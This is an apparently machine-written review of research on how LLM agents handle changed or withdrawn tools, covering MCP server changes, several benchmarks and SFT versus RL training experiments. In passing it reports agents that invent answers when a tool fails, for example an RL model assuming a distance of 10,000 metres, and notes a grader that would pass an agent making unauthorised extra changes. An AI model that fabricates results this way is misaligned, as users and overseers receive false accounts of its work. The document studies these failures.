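- a new description of a parameter (one of a tool's arguments)
- an added optional parameter
- a replaced tool
- a new tool description together with an added optional parameter

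Only replacing a tool is likely to make an old call invalid. New required parameters and removals were less common. Parameter changes were more common in the hosted servers, while changes to whole tools were more common in the packages. Liu and colleagues suspect that operators of running services avoid larger changes to prevent interruptions.

All 18 patterns concern names, parameters and descriptions, so they can't capture changes in a tool's behavior when its interface stays the same. MCP doesn't reveal such changes either. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) points out that a client and server agree on a version of the protocol, not on a release of the tool. A retry, a reconnection or a gradual software update can then send a call to a different release from the one whose description the model read. The call is still valid, but it may send data to another destination or give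 other people access to that data. The paper demonstrates the fault with existing software releases.

Developers of code libraries, which agents use when they write programs, publish release notes, so changes in the libraries' behaviour are better documented. A program that calls a removed function stops with an error, but other changes produce no error. *Accepted but Wrong* collects 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In one of them, Python's `sum()` function became more accurate, so new totals no longer matched those in a stored ledger.

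The researchers then examined repairs to programs that such changes had broken. They ran every possible repair from a fixed set of code fragments and found that a check on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong ones. When they added one input based on the release note, the share fell to 6.5%. They also let models write whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran without errors, the check on typical inputs accepted 51.7% of those from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and 71.3% of those from GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. The extra input cut these shares to 11.4% and 48.1%. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are less certain.

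An agent that tries an updated library on its usual inputs can therefore mistake failure for success. The researchers chose changes that suited their test, so their collection can't show what share of all library changes are silent. For some tasks, they searched the whole menu of repairs and found no correct one. An agent should decline those tasks, and a low success rate on them would not be evidence about the quality of its policy.

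### A benchmark of altered servers

Liu and colleagues wanted to test agents on several versions of the same servers. Old versions often no longer ran, because web addresses had stopped working or other software had changed, so the researchers had a language model imitate developers' work. In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 chose one of 11 types of change and rewrote a server's source code to make it. Four types alter whole tools, four alter parameters and three alter only descriptions. The researchers told the model to keep the original functions working, and a second model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote test cases to check the altered tools.

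The benchmark has 123 servers with 1,272 tools, none of which needs an access key. DeepSeek-Chat also wrote the 201 tasks, each of which combines tools from several servers. In one task, the agent must find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel plan. On average, the agent sees about 26 tools per task and needs 4.4 calls.

Twelve models attempted the tasks three times: on the original servers, after three rounds of changes to the servers, and after five. DeepSeek-Chat then scored each attempt from 1 to 10 on how well it fulfilled the task. The table shows results for six of the models.

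| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

Nine of the 12 models scored lower after five rounds than at the start. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.3 70B stayed below 4 throughout, and Liu and colleagues conclude that these two models failed too often for the changes to matter. That explanation doesn't account for Gemma 4 31B, which started at 5.05 and held steady.

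Each score is an average of five evaluations. If the reported variances describe single evaluations, the drop is about five standard errors for GPT-5.4 and just under two for Claude Opus 4.6. The drop for GPT-5.4 is clearly more than noise between runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 may have lost very little. This calculation leaves out the uncertainty from testing on only these 201 tasks.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the errors of the three strongest models by type. Mistakes in planning and in interpreting tool results each rose by about 35%, while invalid calls and unsuitable tool choices did not increase significantly. The models could evidently still read a new schema and write a valid call, but they were worse at combining calls into a working sequence.

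The effect varied widely with the type of change. Adding a tool was associated with a fall of 0.96 points, adding a tool while rewriting the descriptions of related ones with a fall of 0.90, and rewriting a single tool's description with a fall of 0.81. Removing a tool was associated with a fall of only 0.13, while replacing a tool and removing parameters were associated with gains of 0.10 and 0.08. However, when several changes affected the same task, Liu and colleagues divided the effect evenly among them, so a harmless change that often occurred alongside a harmful one would be assigned part of the harmful one's effect.

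### Why the scores fell

Outdated policies can explain the lower scores only if the models had learned something about the original servers that was no longer true. Nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows whether they had. The servers are public packages, so some of their code may be in the training data, but the benchmark doesn't measure this. The agents also saw the current description of every tool, so their errors can't come from a stale tool list, and the test doesn't cover silent changes.

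Task selection could make success fall even without any outdated knowledge. DeepSeek-Chat rated how solvable each task was with the original tools, and the researchers discarded every task that scored below 9 out of 10. They also had agents attempt the remaining tasks before the final selection. In an invented example, the old and new versions of a server each support 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks, with 600 in common. Screening on the old version keeps the 700 tasks it supports, but the new version supports only 600 of those. Success would therefore fall by 14% even though the two versions are equally good. The closeness of this figure to the measured falls is a coincidence. Screening on the new version would instead make success 14% lower on the old version.

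Liu and colleagues also tested models on 86 of the tasks using older versions of 50 servers that still ran. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.33 and 6.47, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.40 and 7.10. They take this as confirmation that real changes cause the same trouble as simulated ones. However, the older versions had been public for longer, so a model with outdated knowledge should have done comparatively well on them. Scores fell when the servers differed from the version used to screen the tasks, whether the code was newer or older, which fits the selection of tasks better than it fits outdated training. The older servers may also have been worse, since the number of tools per server grew over time.

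Selection can't fully explain the losses, because they differed so much between models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 started with scores within 0.1 points of one another and faced the same tasks on the same servers. After five rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 had lost 0.38 points and the other two had each lost about 1 point. If the changes had made many tasks impossible, Claude Opus 4.6 would have failed those tasks too. Most of the other two models' loss must therefore come from tasks that were still at least partly achievable.

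One recorded attempt shows how this can happen. A server's train search gained two optional parameters, minimum and maximum price. GPT-5.4 didn't need them but filled in zero for both. The search then returned no trains, the agent repeated similar calls, and it scored 4 instead of 10. The attempt shows that GPT-5.4 misread an unfamiliar option and failed to correct itself, but not that it was following an old habit.

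Adding tools can also make a task harder for any agent, because a longer list contains more ways to go wrong. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a similar effect with Qwen3.5-9B in a much simpler test of 300 dialogues. Accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points when they reworded the tool description, 0.7 when they renamed parameters, and 4.7 when they added one distracting tool with an overlapping description. Each dialogue had originally offered only one tool, so the addition introduced a choice between tools. The same small model showed no loss in *MCPEvol-Bench*, which supports the view that its scores there were too low to fall much further.

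The small effect of removing tools also needs careful interpretation, because when Claude Opus 4.5 removed a tool in this benchmark, it had instructions to build that tool's main functions into another one. This is like Birch taking over Alder's airlines on the day Alder closes, which real operators seldom arrange for their users. The result shows that models cope well with a tidier set of tools, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a service closes.

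Liu and colleagues instruct the scoring model to count a requirement as met even if the route was roundabout, but later in the same instructions they give no credit for that part when a task is completed with one redundant call. A fall in the score could therefore partly reflect detours on the way to correct answers. Three human experts ranked attempts from the three stages, and their rankings agreed well with the scoring model's, with average correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. This agreement supports the order of the stages, but it doesn't confirm how large the falls between them are.

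Finally, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 three kinds of help on the servers that had gone through five rounds of change. Its score rose from 6.24 to 6.52 when it planned its steps in advance, to 6.60 when it reflected on its failures, and to 6.71 when it could reuse procedures from memory. Memory recovered almost half of the 0.99 points that GPT-5.4 had lost. But they tested this help only on the altered servers. If it would have raised the score on the original servers by as much, it improved the agent in general without making it more adaptable. Experiments that control the training data can distinguish between these explanations more directly.

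### Tasks that change along with the tools

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, changed data, schemas and tools together. Their system, ProEvolve, stores a simulated online shop as a graph. Each node is a kind of information, such as a customer's orders, and each link is a tool that leads from one kind to another. To introduce payment by instalments, ProEvolve adds the necessary data, the links to existing orders and the tools that use them.

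Li and colleagues started with a shop that had 51 tools and produced 50 histories of changes to it. In each history, the shop first gains a new capability, then gains shortcuts, such as one tool that replaces a chain of calls, and finally loses tools or data. They generated 3,000 tasks and measured the share of steps in each task at which the agent got the information it needed.

| Model | Original shop | After additions | After shortcuts | After removals |
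|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

These results are nearly the reverse of those from *MCPEvol-Bench*. Additions helped three of the five models and barely hurt the other two, while all five did worse after removals than at the step before. The designs of the two benchmarks can explain the difference. Liu and colleagues kept their tasks fixed, so the agent could complete every task without the added tools, which mostly distracted it. Li and colleagues drew new tasks from each version of the shop, so the added tools could be useful or even necessary.

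The scores are also hard to compare because each version has new tasks. Li and colleagues present the differences between versions as measures of specific abilities, such as recovery from lost tools. But a score of 0.77 before tools were removed and one of 0.45 afterward come from different sets of tasks, and the later set may be harder. They gave each version the same mix of easy, medium and hard tasks, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

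The low scores after removals are also unlikely to come from outdated knowledge, because the shop is synthetic and the models had probably never seen its original version in training. The main test gave them no record of earlier versions. GPT-5 made 20.6 calls per task after removals, compared with 8.1 in the original shop, and Li and colleagues report that it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. It failed to respond to feedback within the task, whatever it had learned in training.

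In a further test, Li and colleagues gave some agents outdated knowledge by supplying the full record of earlier interactions, or a summary of it, before they worked in a changed shop. Most models then made fewer calls but succeeded no more often, and some succeeded less often. DeepSeek V3.2, by contrast, made more calls but succeeded more often with either kind of record. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with the full record and got worse with the summary. Li and colleagues suggest that the summary made old tools seem more widely available than they were. Because the researchers could control the outdated information in the context, this test is better evidence of harm from outdated experience than the comparison between versions. However, a long record can distract a model even when it is accurate, so the record's age may not explain all of the harm.

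### The same search tool with different contents

Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, isolated a change in relevance by limiting web search by date. They removed half or three quarters of the words from the abstracts of papers on scientific breakthroughs and asked agents to restore them. The agents could search Google for material published up to a cutoff, which was set three years before the paper appeared, in the year it appeared, or three years after. With the earliest cutoff, a search can return background to the discovery but not the paper itself.

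The date limit affected how closely the completed abstracts matched the originals, but it mattered less for the more capable of the three models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, all of which are now old. This is probably because the agent could use the model's stored knowledge when a search returned little of value. A more capable model has more of this knowledge, perhaps including the abstract itself, so its results suffer less when the search gets worse.

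In a second test, Xian and colleagues gave each agent a set of search tools, each covering one year. By default, the agents chose the most recent year, even for papers published long before it. GPT-4-turbo explored other dates when instructed to reason step by step about which period was relevant. Its similarity score on 2015 papers with half their words missing rose from 0.78 to 0.86, while the score for GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 0.79 to 0.61. The weaker model made more errors when following the longer instructions. These differences are small and come from a workshop paper that gives no margins of error. They suggest that simply preferring the newest tool does not fix outdated habits, because the best tool depends on the task.

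In all of these tests, the agent could see what each tool offered, including the date range. Tests in which a reliable tool becomes unreliable without notice are a separate kind of evidence.

### Newer models in a changing set of services

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models and avoids two weaknesses of the earlier benchmarks. It simulates services in 42 domains and takes them through six successive versions. Each change renames, splits or merges tools but keeps every original capability available. The researchers replayed a working solution for each task in each version to ensure that no change made a task impossible. A program scores each attempt by checking whether the agent made all the necessary changes to a database, so no language model has to judge the result. The program ignores any additional changes, so an agent that also altered something it shouldn't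 have could still pass.

GPT-5.5 had the best result, scoring 42.3% with OpenAI's Codex harness and 31.7% without it. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 41.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 30.0%. These overall success scores show that the tasks are hard for newer models, but not how much of the difficulty comes from change, since the agents also had to hold a conversation and find the right tools in a large catalogue with some misleading descriptions.

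The Codex agent found 90% of the tools that the most efficient solution needed, but only 20% of the tools it selected belonged to that solution. This supports the idea that overlapping tools in the catalogue make the choice harder, whether or not the model learned an older set.

Qiao and colleagues also compared the number of calls in each successful attempt with the minimum needed. The minimum averaged 64% of the actual number for GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness and 41% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. Some of the extra calls are ordinary waste. Others can come from repeating a familiar sequence of calls after a shorter one has become available, as when the travel agent keeps calling Alder after Birch has improved.

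## Experiments that train on fixed tools and test on altered ones

Researchers who train a model themselves know which tools it learned to use, unlike outsiders testing a commercial model. They can fine-tune it on a fixed set of tools, then test it with both the original tools and altered ones. They can repeat the test on the same model after different fine-tuning, or none. If the altered tools only make the questions harder, all versions of the model should lose a similar share of their score. If one set of training data leads to a much larger loss on the same questions, that data is part of the cause.

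### Old descriptions and a changed server

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, ran such an experiment on questions from ToolQA, an existing benchmark whose questions require tools. They concern seven collections of data, such as flight records, coffee prices and people's diaries. The agent has 11 tools that search text, load and filter databases, follow links between authors and papers, and run code, plus a twelfth that submits the answer. GPT-4 wrote two altered versions of the 11 tools. `LoadDB`, for instance, became `InitializeDatabase` in the first altered set and `Init_DB` in the second. The resulting benchmark, ToolQA-D, has 700 easy and 730 hard test questions.

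Only the server changes between tests. The prompt always describes the original tools and includes three worked examples of their use. When an agent calls `LoadDB` on an altered server, it gets an error message that names the replacement and shows an example of the new argument. But other mistakes, such as a wrong argument name, can produce a vague message that doesn't identify the fault.

Chen and colleagues write that their prompts contain no hint that a tool may change. However, the prompt in their appendix includes an instruction to record a new description when the model finds that a tool has been withdrawn and gets the replacement to work. Every model received this instruction, so the comparison is fair, but the test is a little easier than they imply.

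### How ToolEVO collects its training data

ToolEVO is the training method that Chen and colleagues propose. It lets a model practise on a server that doesn't match the prompt and then fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts. An untrained model may rarely recover from a withdrawn tool, so the method uses Monte Carlo tree search to find recoveries. This kind of search tries many continuations of the same task and spends more effort on the promising ones. At each point s in an attempt, it gives every possible next action a the score

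Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

and follows the action with the highest score. Q is the average reward after that action so far, where a solved task earns 1 and a failed one −1. P is the probability that the model itself gives the action, N(s) counts the visits to this point, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, and c is 1.25.

Suppose the model has just received an error for a withdrawn tool. It gives repeating the old call a probability of 0.8 and calling the replacement 0.2. The search has tried repeating the call nine times and failed each time, so repeating it scores −1 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3/10 = −0.7. If an untried action starts with an average of 0, the replacement scores 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/1 = 0.75. The search tries the replacement next, although the model alone would choose it only one time in five.

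From the selected point, the model proposes five next steps. The search follows one of them to the end of the task and uses the result to update the averages along the path. After an error, the model writes a possible explanation and tries again within the same branch. Once a replacement tool works, the model can call `UpdateTool` to add the new description to its prompt for use in later steps of the attempt.

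The researchers built 20 search trees for each training question, kept up to four successful attempts per question and fine-tuned the model on them. They did this separately for two small open models, collecting 27,823 attempts for Llama3-8B and 32,034 for Qwen2-7B. The server ran the first altered set of tools throughout. For comparison, they trained static versions of both models with the same search and fine-tuning, but with the original tools on the server. The static versions had more training examples, 35,830 and 37,985, so a shortage of data can't explain their weaknesses.

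### What static training gained and lost

The table shows the percentage of easy questions that each version answered correctly.

| Model and training | Original tools | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no fine-tuning | 35.5 | 31.5 | 10.7 |
| Llama3-8B, static | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama3-8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, no fine-tuning | 48.2 | 41.5 | 42.4 |
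| Qwen2-7B, static | 68.8 | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 | 68.7 | 65.3 |

Llama3-8B with static training lost 33 points on the first altered set and 50 on the second. A harder task can't explain most of this drop, because the ToolEVO version of the same model still answered more than 60% of the questions on both sets. The pattern was the same on hard questions, where the static Llama3-8B fell from 29.5% to 13.0% on the first altered set and 9.0% on the second, while the ToolEVO version went from 30.3% to 28.9% and 28.3%.

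But static training did not, on average, make the models worse than no training. With the original tools, it put Llama3-8B 35 points ahead of the version without fine-tuning. On the altered sets, this lead shrank to 6 and 10 points. Qwen2-7B's lead of 21 points shrank to 5 on the second altered set and became a deficit of 0.7 on the first, which could easily be chance with 700 questions. So most of the benefit of static training depended on the tools staying the same.

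The static models also started from higher scores, so it helps to compare the share of its score that each version kept. On the first altered set, Llama3-8B kept 89% of its score without fine-tuning and 53% after static training. On the second, it kept about 30% with or without static training. Without fine-tuning, its scores on that set collapsed in the flight, coffee, Airbnb and Yelp collections, all of which the agent reaches through the database tools, but held up in the diary and publication collections. One or two awkward database tools may have caused the whole collapse. Qwen2-7B kept 86% of its score on the first set and 88% on the second without fine-tuning, and 59% and 69% after static training, so the second set was no harder for it than the first.

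Static training clearly hurt performance in some collections. On the 100 easy questions about coffee prices, the static Llama3-8B fell from 100% to 14% on the first altered set, while the version without fine-tuning fell from 59% to 44%. The static Qwen2-7B scored 35% on the same questions, compared with 68% without fine-tuning.

Many of the changes in the second altered set are of the same type as those in the first, on which ToolEVO had trained, though the names are mostly new. Both sets rename the argument of `LoadDB` to `DatabaseName`, split a filter into numbered conditions and require a fixed phrase before any Python code. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the second set as completely different. ToolEVO's high scores on it show that the model could apply what it had learned to new names. The scores are weaker evidence that it could handle unfamiliar types of change, and they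 don't cover silent changes.

### How the static model failed

For the second altered set, Chen and colleagues sampled 50 failures from each of four models and sorted them by cause. In 78% of the static Llama3-8B's failures, the model kept calling the withdrawn tool, although each error message included the replacement's name. The share was 2% for the ToolEVO version and 6% each for GPT-4o-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which the researchers had not fine-tuned. The ToolEVO version usually failed by making a planning mistake after it had switched to the new tools.

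The static model therefore had the information it needed but didn't act on it. In the slides for their conference talk, Chen and colleagues attribute this to "extreme confidence in the tool usage provided in the prompt". A memorised habit of calling the old tools would produce the same behaviour, because the training data and the prompt both favoured those tools. Either way, the static training data had no examples of an agent switching tools after such an error.

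The researchers also removed parts of ToolEVO one at a time. Without `UpdateTool`, Llama3-8B's score on the second altered set fell from 61.6% to 55.4% on easy questions and from 28.3% to 21.9% on hard ones. The scores fell much further, to 41.7% and 15.5%, when the researchers removed reflection on ordinary errors but kept it for withdrawn tools. Evidently the agent had to find the replacement tool and also learn how it worked, often from vague error messages.

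Chen and colleagues also altered the tools' names, arguments and reply formats separately. Changing the arguments hurt performance more than changing the names, perhaps because a familiar name makes the change easier to overlook. Changing the reply formats made little difference.

Larger models lost less accuracy without special training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.2% on easy questions with the original tools and 63.5% and 60.2% with the altered ones. GPT-4o's corresponding scores were 59.0%, 54.8% and 56.0%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may recover more reliably when an error names the replacement. The small static models' steep drops are not a reliable estimate for newer models. It is unclear whether the larger models' stability comes from their size or their training.

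### Supervised and reinforcement learning on the same tools

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own mistakes, which might prepare it better for changed tools. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* with Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. They built a database of places in Beijing and replaced the names and telephone numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory. Most of the model's 12 tools take one piece of information and return another. One finds a place's coordinates from its name, another finds the telephone number from the coordinates, and a third finds the name from the telephone number. Others calculate distances or ticket prices. Each task takes one to six tool calls.

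The researchers trained one copy of the model with SFT on recordings of successful attempts and another with RL, using the same 6,050 tasks and similar amounts of compute. The RL reward was 0.8 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for the correct format. They then tested both copies on 880 tasks about places that had not appeared in training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. Where they altered two or three tools separately, it shows the average.

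| Test | No fine-tuning | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged tools | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Random tool name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar tool now forbidden | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Error without advice | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Error names a replacement tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Error gives a new argument value | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
| Pricing rule changes | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
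| New tool combines two old ones | 28.7 | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| Same structure, medical domain | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Reversed dependencies | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

The RL model scored higher than the SFT model in every row and usually kept a larger share of its original score. Both trained models also outperformed the model without fine-tuning in every row, but this was not true at every stage of training. With reversed dependencies, the SFT model scored 13% to 17% after 200 to 600 training steps, below the 20.2% scored by the model without fine-tuning.

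The RL model's advantage could come from its experience with errors as much as from the reward. It made its own mistakes during training and received simple error codes, while the SFT recordings showed only successful calls.

All these tasks belong to one small, artificial setting, so the data can't support broad claims about how LLM agents generalize. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that new environments can differ in background knowledge, observations and action interfaces all at once. The medical test changes the requests, tools and replies together, but the tools still connect to one another in the same way as in training. Lv and colleagues also replaced their distance tool with a live driving-distance service from Amap, a mapping provider, and retrained both models. They report the same patterns, which makes it less likely that the artificial replies caused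 them. But they introduced the changes themselves, so the check doesn't show how often such changes occur in practice or how severe they are.

### Reliance on memorised names

A random tool name removes information that any agent could use, so some of the loss after a renaming comes from a harder task. When Lv and colleagues replaced a tool's name with a label such as `Tool_a2fb`, the model without fine-tuning lost 24% of its score and the SFT model lost 21%. This test alone therefore doesn't show that SFT made the model depend on names. *Live API-Bench* (2025) also found losses when it replaced function names with "func" and a number. Agents did slightly worse on one dataset and failed severely on two others.

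A much smaller change isolates the effect of memorised names. Lv and colleagues renamed `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, which leaves its meaning clear. The original model's score stayed at about 29%, and the RL model's fell only from 91.4% to 90.9%. The SFT model's score fell from 82.3% to 66.9%, and its share of invalid calls rose from about 0.5% to 17%. Giving the same tool a random name lowered the SFT model's score by about as much, to 66.8%, while a full paraphrase, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, lowered it by only four points. Perhaps the model is more likely to revert to the memorised name when the new one closely resembles it.

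In the test with a forbidden tool, the old name remains on the list but its new description rules out the old use. The ticket-price tool, for example, now calculates only a service fee, and a tool with an unfamiliar name gives the actual price. The description is current, so an agent that reads it has no reason to use the old tool. The rate of calls to the old price tool was 23% for the SFT model, 5% for the RL model and 2% for the model without fine-tuning. Training had made the model more likely to call the familiar name, far more with SFT than with RL. Reading the description did not always prevent the mistake. In one failed attempt, the model wrote that the tool returned a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai for testing, and then submitted that distance as its answer.

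Developers can weaken this dependence by hiding names during training. *Hammer* (2024) reports a test in which random strings replaced the names of functions and their arguments, while the descriptions still contained all the necessary information. The accuracy of xLAM-1B-fc, a small function-calling model, dropped sharply, but the Hammer model, which was trained with masked function names, lost much less. Masking doesn't seem to harm performance with ordinary names. In *ToolPRM* (2025), which trains a model to guide the writing of function calls, masking the names in some training examples raised the average score on a standard benchmark from 84.9% to 85.6%.

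### Responses to errors, shortcuts and reversed steps

The two trained models differed most in how they used error messages. When a tool reported only that it was unavailable, the SFT model answered 55.3% of the tasks correctly and the RL model 67.7%. When the error also named a replacement, the RL model rose to 89.1%, close to its score with unchanged tools, while the SFT model gained only two points.

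In one example, the distance tool required a `mode` argument, which was 2 in training. In the test, the tool returned an error stating that `mode` must now be 3. The RL model repeated the call with 3 and got the distance. The SFT model mentioned the new value, invented an explanation of what it meant, and looked up the name for a telephone number instead.

Lv and colleagues also score how quickly each model adapts, using e^−(n − 1), where n is the number of repeated failed calls. A model that switches after one failure scores 1, and one that switches after two scores 0.37. When the error named a replacement, the RL model scored at least 0.99 and the SFT model between 0.12 and 0.32. Some of the SFT model's scores in the `mode` test are exactly zero. The formula can't produce zero for a model that makes about three calls per task, so the researchers probably gave zero to attempts that never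 adapted.

The new combined tools test whether a model adopts an improvement it doesn't need. One of them, for instance, finds a telephone number from the place's name in one call, where training had required two. Both trained models kept their accuracy, since the old route still worked. But the new tools accounted for at most about 1% of the SFT model's calls, compared with 4% to 15% for the RL model and 6% to 28% for the model without fine-tuning. The largest drop in the RL model's average number of calls was from 2.68 to 2.49. Training on the longer route had made both models less likely to use the shorter one, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

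Both trained models did much worse when the dependencies between tools were reversed. In training, the tools led from a name to coordinates, from coordinates to a telephone number, and from a telephone number back to a name. In the test, they ran in the opposite direction, and their descriptions were updated to match. The SFT and RL models each lost about 52% of their scores, while the original model lost 31%. The original model's loss suggests that the reversed tools were somewhat harder to use regardless of training. The trained models' additional loss fits Lv and colleagues' explanation that these models had learned a fixed order of steps. The RL model also made fewer calls per attempt, falling from an average of 2.68 to 1.81, so it often stopped before it had followed the new chain.

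Both models also did badly when a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed. The right response is to report that the task can't be completed. The SFT model almost never did this and usually invented an answer as if the tool had worked. The RL model usually detected the failure and sometimes refused, but it often guessed. In one attempt, it reported that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres.

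The reward helps explain the guessing. Every training task had an answer, so a refusal in the correct format could score at most 0.2. A guess in the correct format scored, on average, 0.2 plus 0.8 times its chance of being right. Refusing was therefore never the better choice during training, and the reward gave the model no incentive to learn when to refuse.

### Whether more training makes a model less robust

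The figures from Lv and colleagues only partly support their statement that robustness declines as training continues. In the forbidden-tool test with the ticket-price tool, where the losses were largest, the SFT model's loss shrank from 67.7% of its normal score after 200 steps to 53.9% after 400, 51.3% after 600 and 50.4% after 800, while its accuracy rose from 21% to 41%. The results with an extra digit in the tool name fit the claim better. The SFT model kept 98% of its normal score after 200 steps, 73% after 400 and 81% after 800.

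For the RL model, the relative loss did grow with training. It kept an average of 89% of its normal score across the three forbidden tools after 40 steps, and 75% after 280. But its accuracy in the altered test rose from 48% to 69%. Longer RL training improved performance with both familiar and altered tools, so stopping early to narrow the gap between them would have produced a worse agent in either setting.

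### Adding disruptions to the recordings

If the SFT model failed because its recordings showed only success, better recordings should help. Lv and colleagues tested this with perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, which replaces 30% of the clean training examples with modified ones. They make three kinds of modification:

- **Feedback:** the tool returns an unexpected reply, such as an instruction to use another tool, and the recording continues with a correct recovery.
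- **Fatal errors:** a necessary tool fails for good, and the recording ends with a refusal.
- **Names:** another model rewrites tool names and descriptions or adds noise to them.

In the travel example, a feedback recording would show a call to Alder, a message that Alder has closed and Birch should be used instead, and then a successful call to Birch. The model learns from the whole sequence, including the call to Birch after the message.

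The table shows the results after 800 training steps. The first three columns give the change in accuracy relative to the score with unchanged tools, and the last gives the share of impossible tasks that the model refused.

| Training data | Forbidden tool | Replacement named | Reversed dependencies, as labelled | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
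| All three modifications | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |
| Feedback only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Names only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |

Each modification mainly helped with the problem it resembled. Training on recoveries taught the model to follow a redirection but hardly ever to refuse, and training on refusals did the reverse. Changing names helped most with forbidden tools and also in the third column. The share of modified examples mattered less. When it was 20% or 40% instead of 30%, losses stayed between 5% and 16%, and refusals between 90% and 97%.

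The headline figures are relative changes, so −50.4% means that accuracy fell from 82.3% to 40.8%, the result for the worst of the three forbidden tools. The third column matches the detailed results for the medical test, where accuracy fell from 82.3% to 59.2%, a loss of 28%, rather than those for reversed dependencies, where the SFT model lost 52%. The improvement to −9.8% therefore probably concerns the change of domain, and it remains unknown whether the method helps with reversed dependencies. The second column's loss of 45.3% is also larger than the worst loss in the detailed results for that test, which is 41%.

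After only 200 steps, the method appears to have raised accuracy on the forbidden-tool test 28.6% above the normal score. That baseline is poor, since the ordinary SFT model at this stage scored 65.6% on plain requests but 84.7% when irrelevant text surrounded the same requests.

The modified recordings also resemble the tests. Lv and colleagues generated them without using the test set's specific variations, but one example they give of the added feedback is tool redirection, which the second column tests. As with ToolEVO, success here shows that a model can learn to handle a type of disruption it has practised. Both methods use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so SFT doesn't inevitably produce the weakness seen in the ordinary SFT models. That weakness depends heavily on whether the recordings include failures and good responses to them.

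The refusal rate of 99.6% covers only impossible tasks. An agent that gave up after every error would also score highly, but it would fail whenever Birch could replace Alder. The small losses in the other tests suggest that the model didn't refuse most solvable tasks, but Lv and colleagues don't report its refusal rate on these tasks or its accuracy with unchanged tools. Without those two figures, it is unclear how much, if at all, learning to refuse made the model worse at solvable tasks.

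## Tests in which the reliable tool changes without warning

In most of the training experiments, the agent could tell what had changed from an error message or a new description. Real tools often stop working without either. The agent then has to infer from failed calls that it can no longer rely on a tool, and try others until one works. Several researchers have tested this ability in released models. Their tests show how agents respond when failed calls are their only evidence, but can't show how training produced that behaviour.

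### A card-sorting test for agents

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychology test in which a person sorts cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The examiner says only whether each choice is right or wrong. Once the person has worked out the rule, such as sorting by colour, the examiner changes it without saying so. Psychologists call the mistakes a person makes by still following the old rule perseverative errors.

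In Ye's version, the agent chooses tools instead of sorting cards. In each turn, a user asks it to find a time for a meeting and draft a message about it. Fifteen tools are meant to look up free times, in three groups of five, called A, B and C here. They take the same arguments, and their names and descriptions don't indicate which group works. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the others return a failure with no explanation. The agent also has supporting tools that always work, such as one that compares time zones. It must not send messages or create calendar entries unless the user asks.

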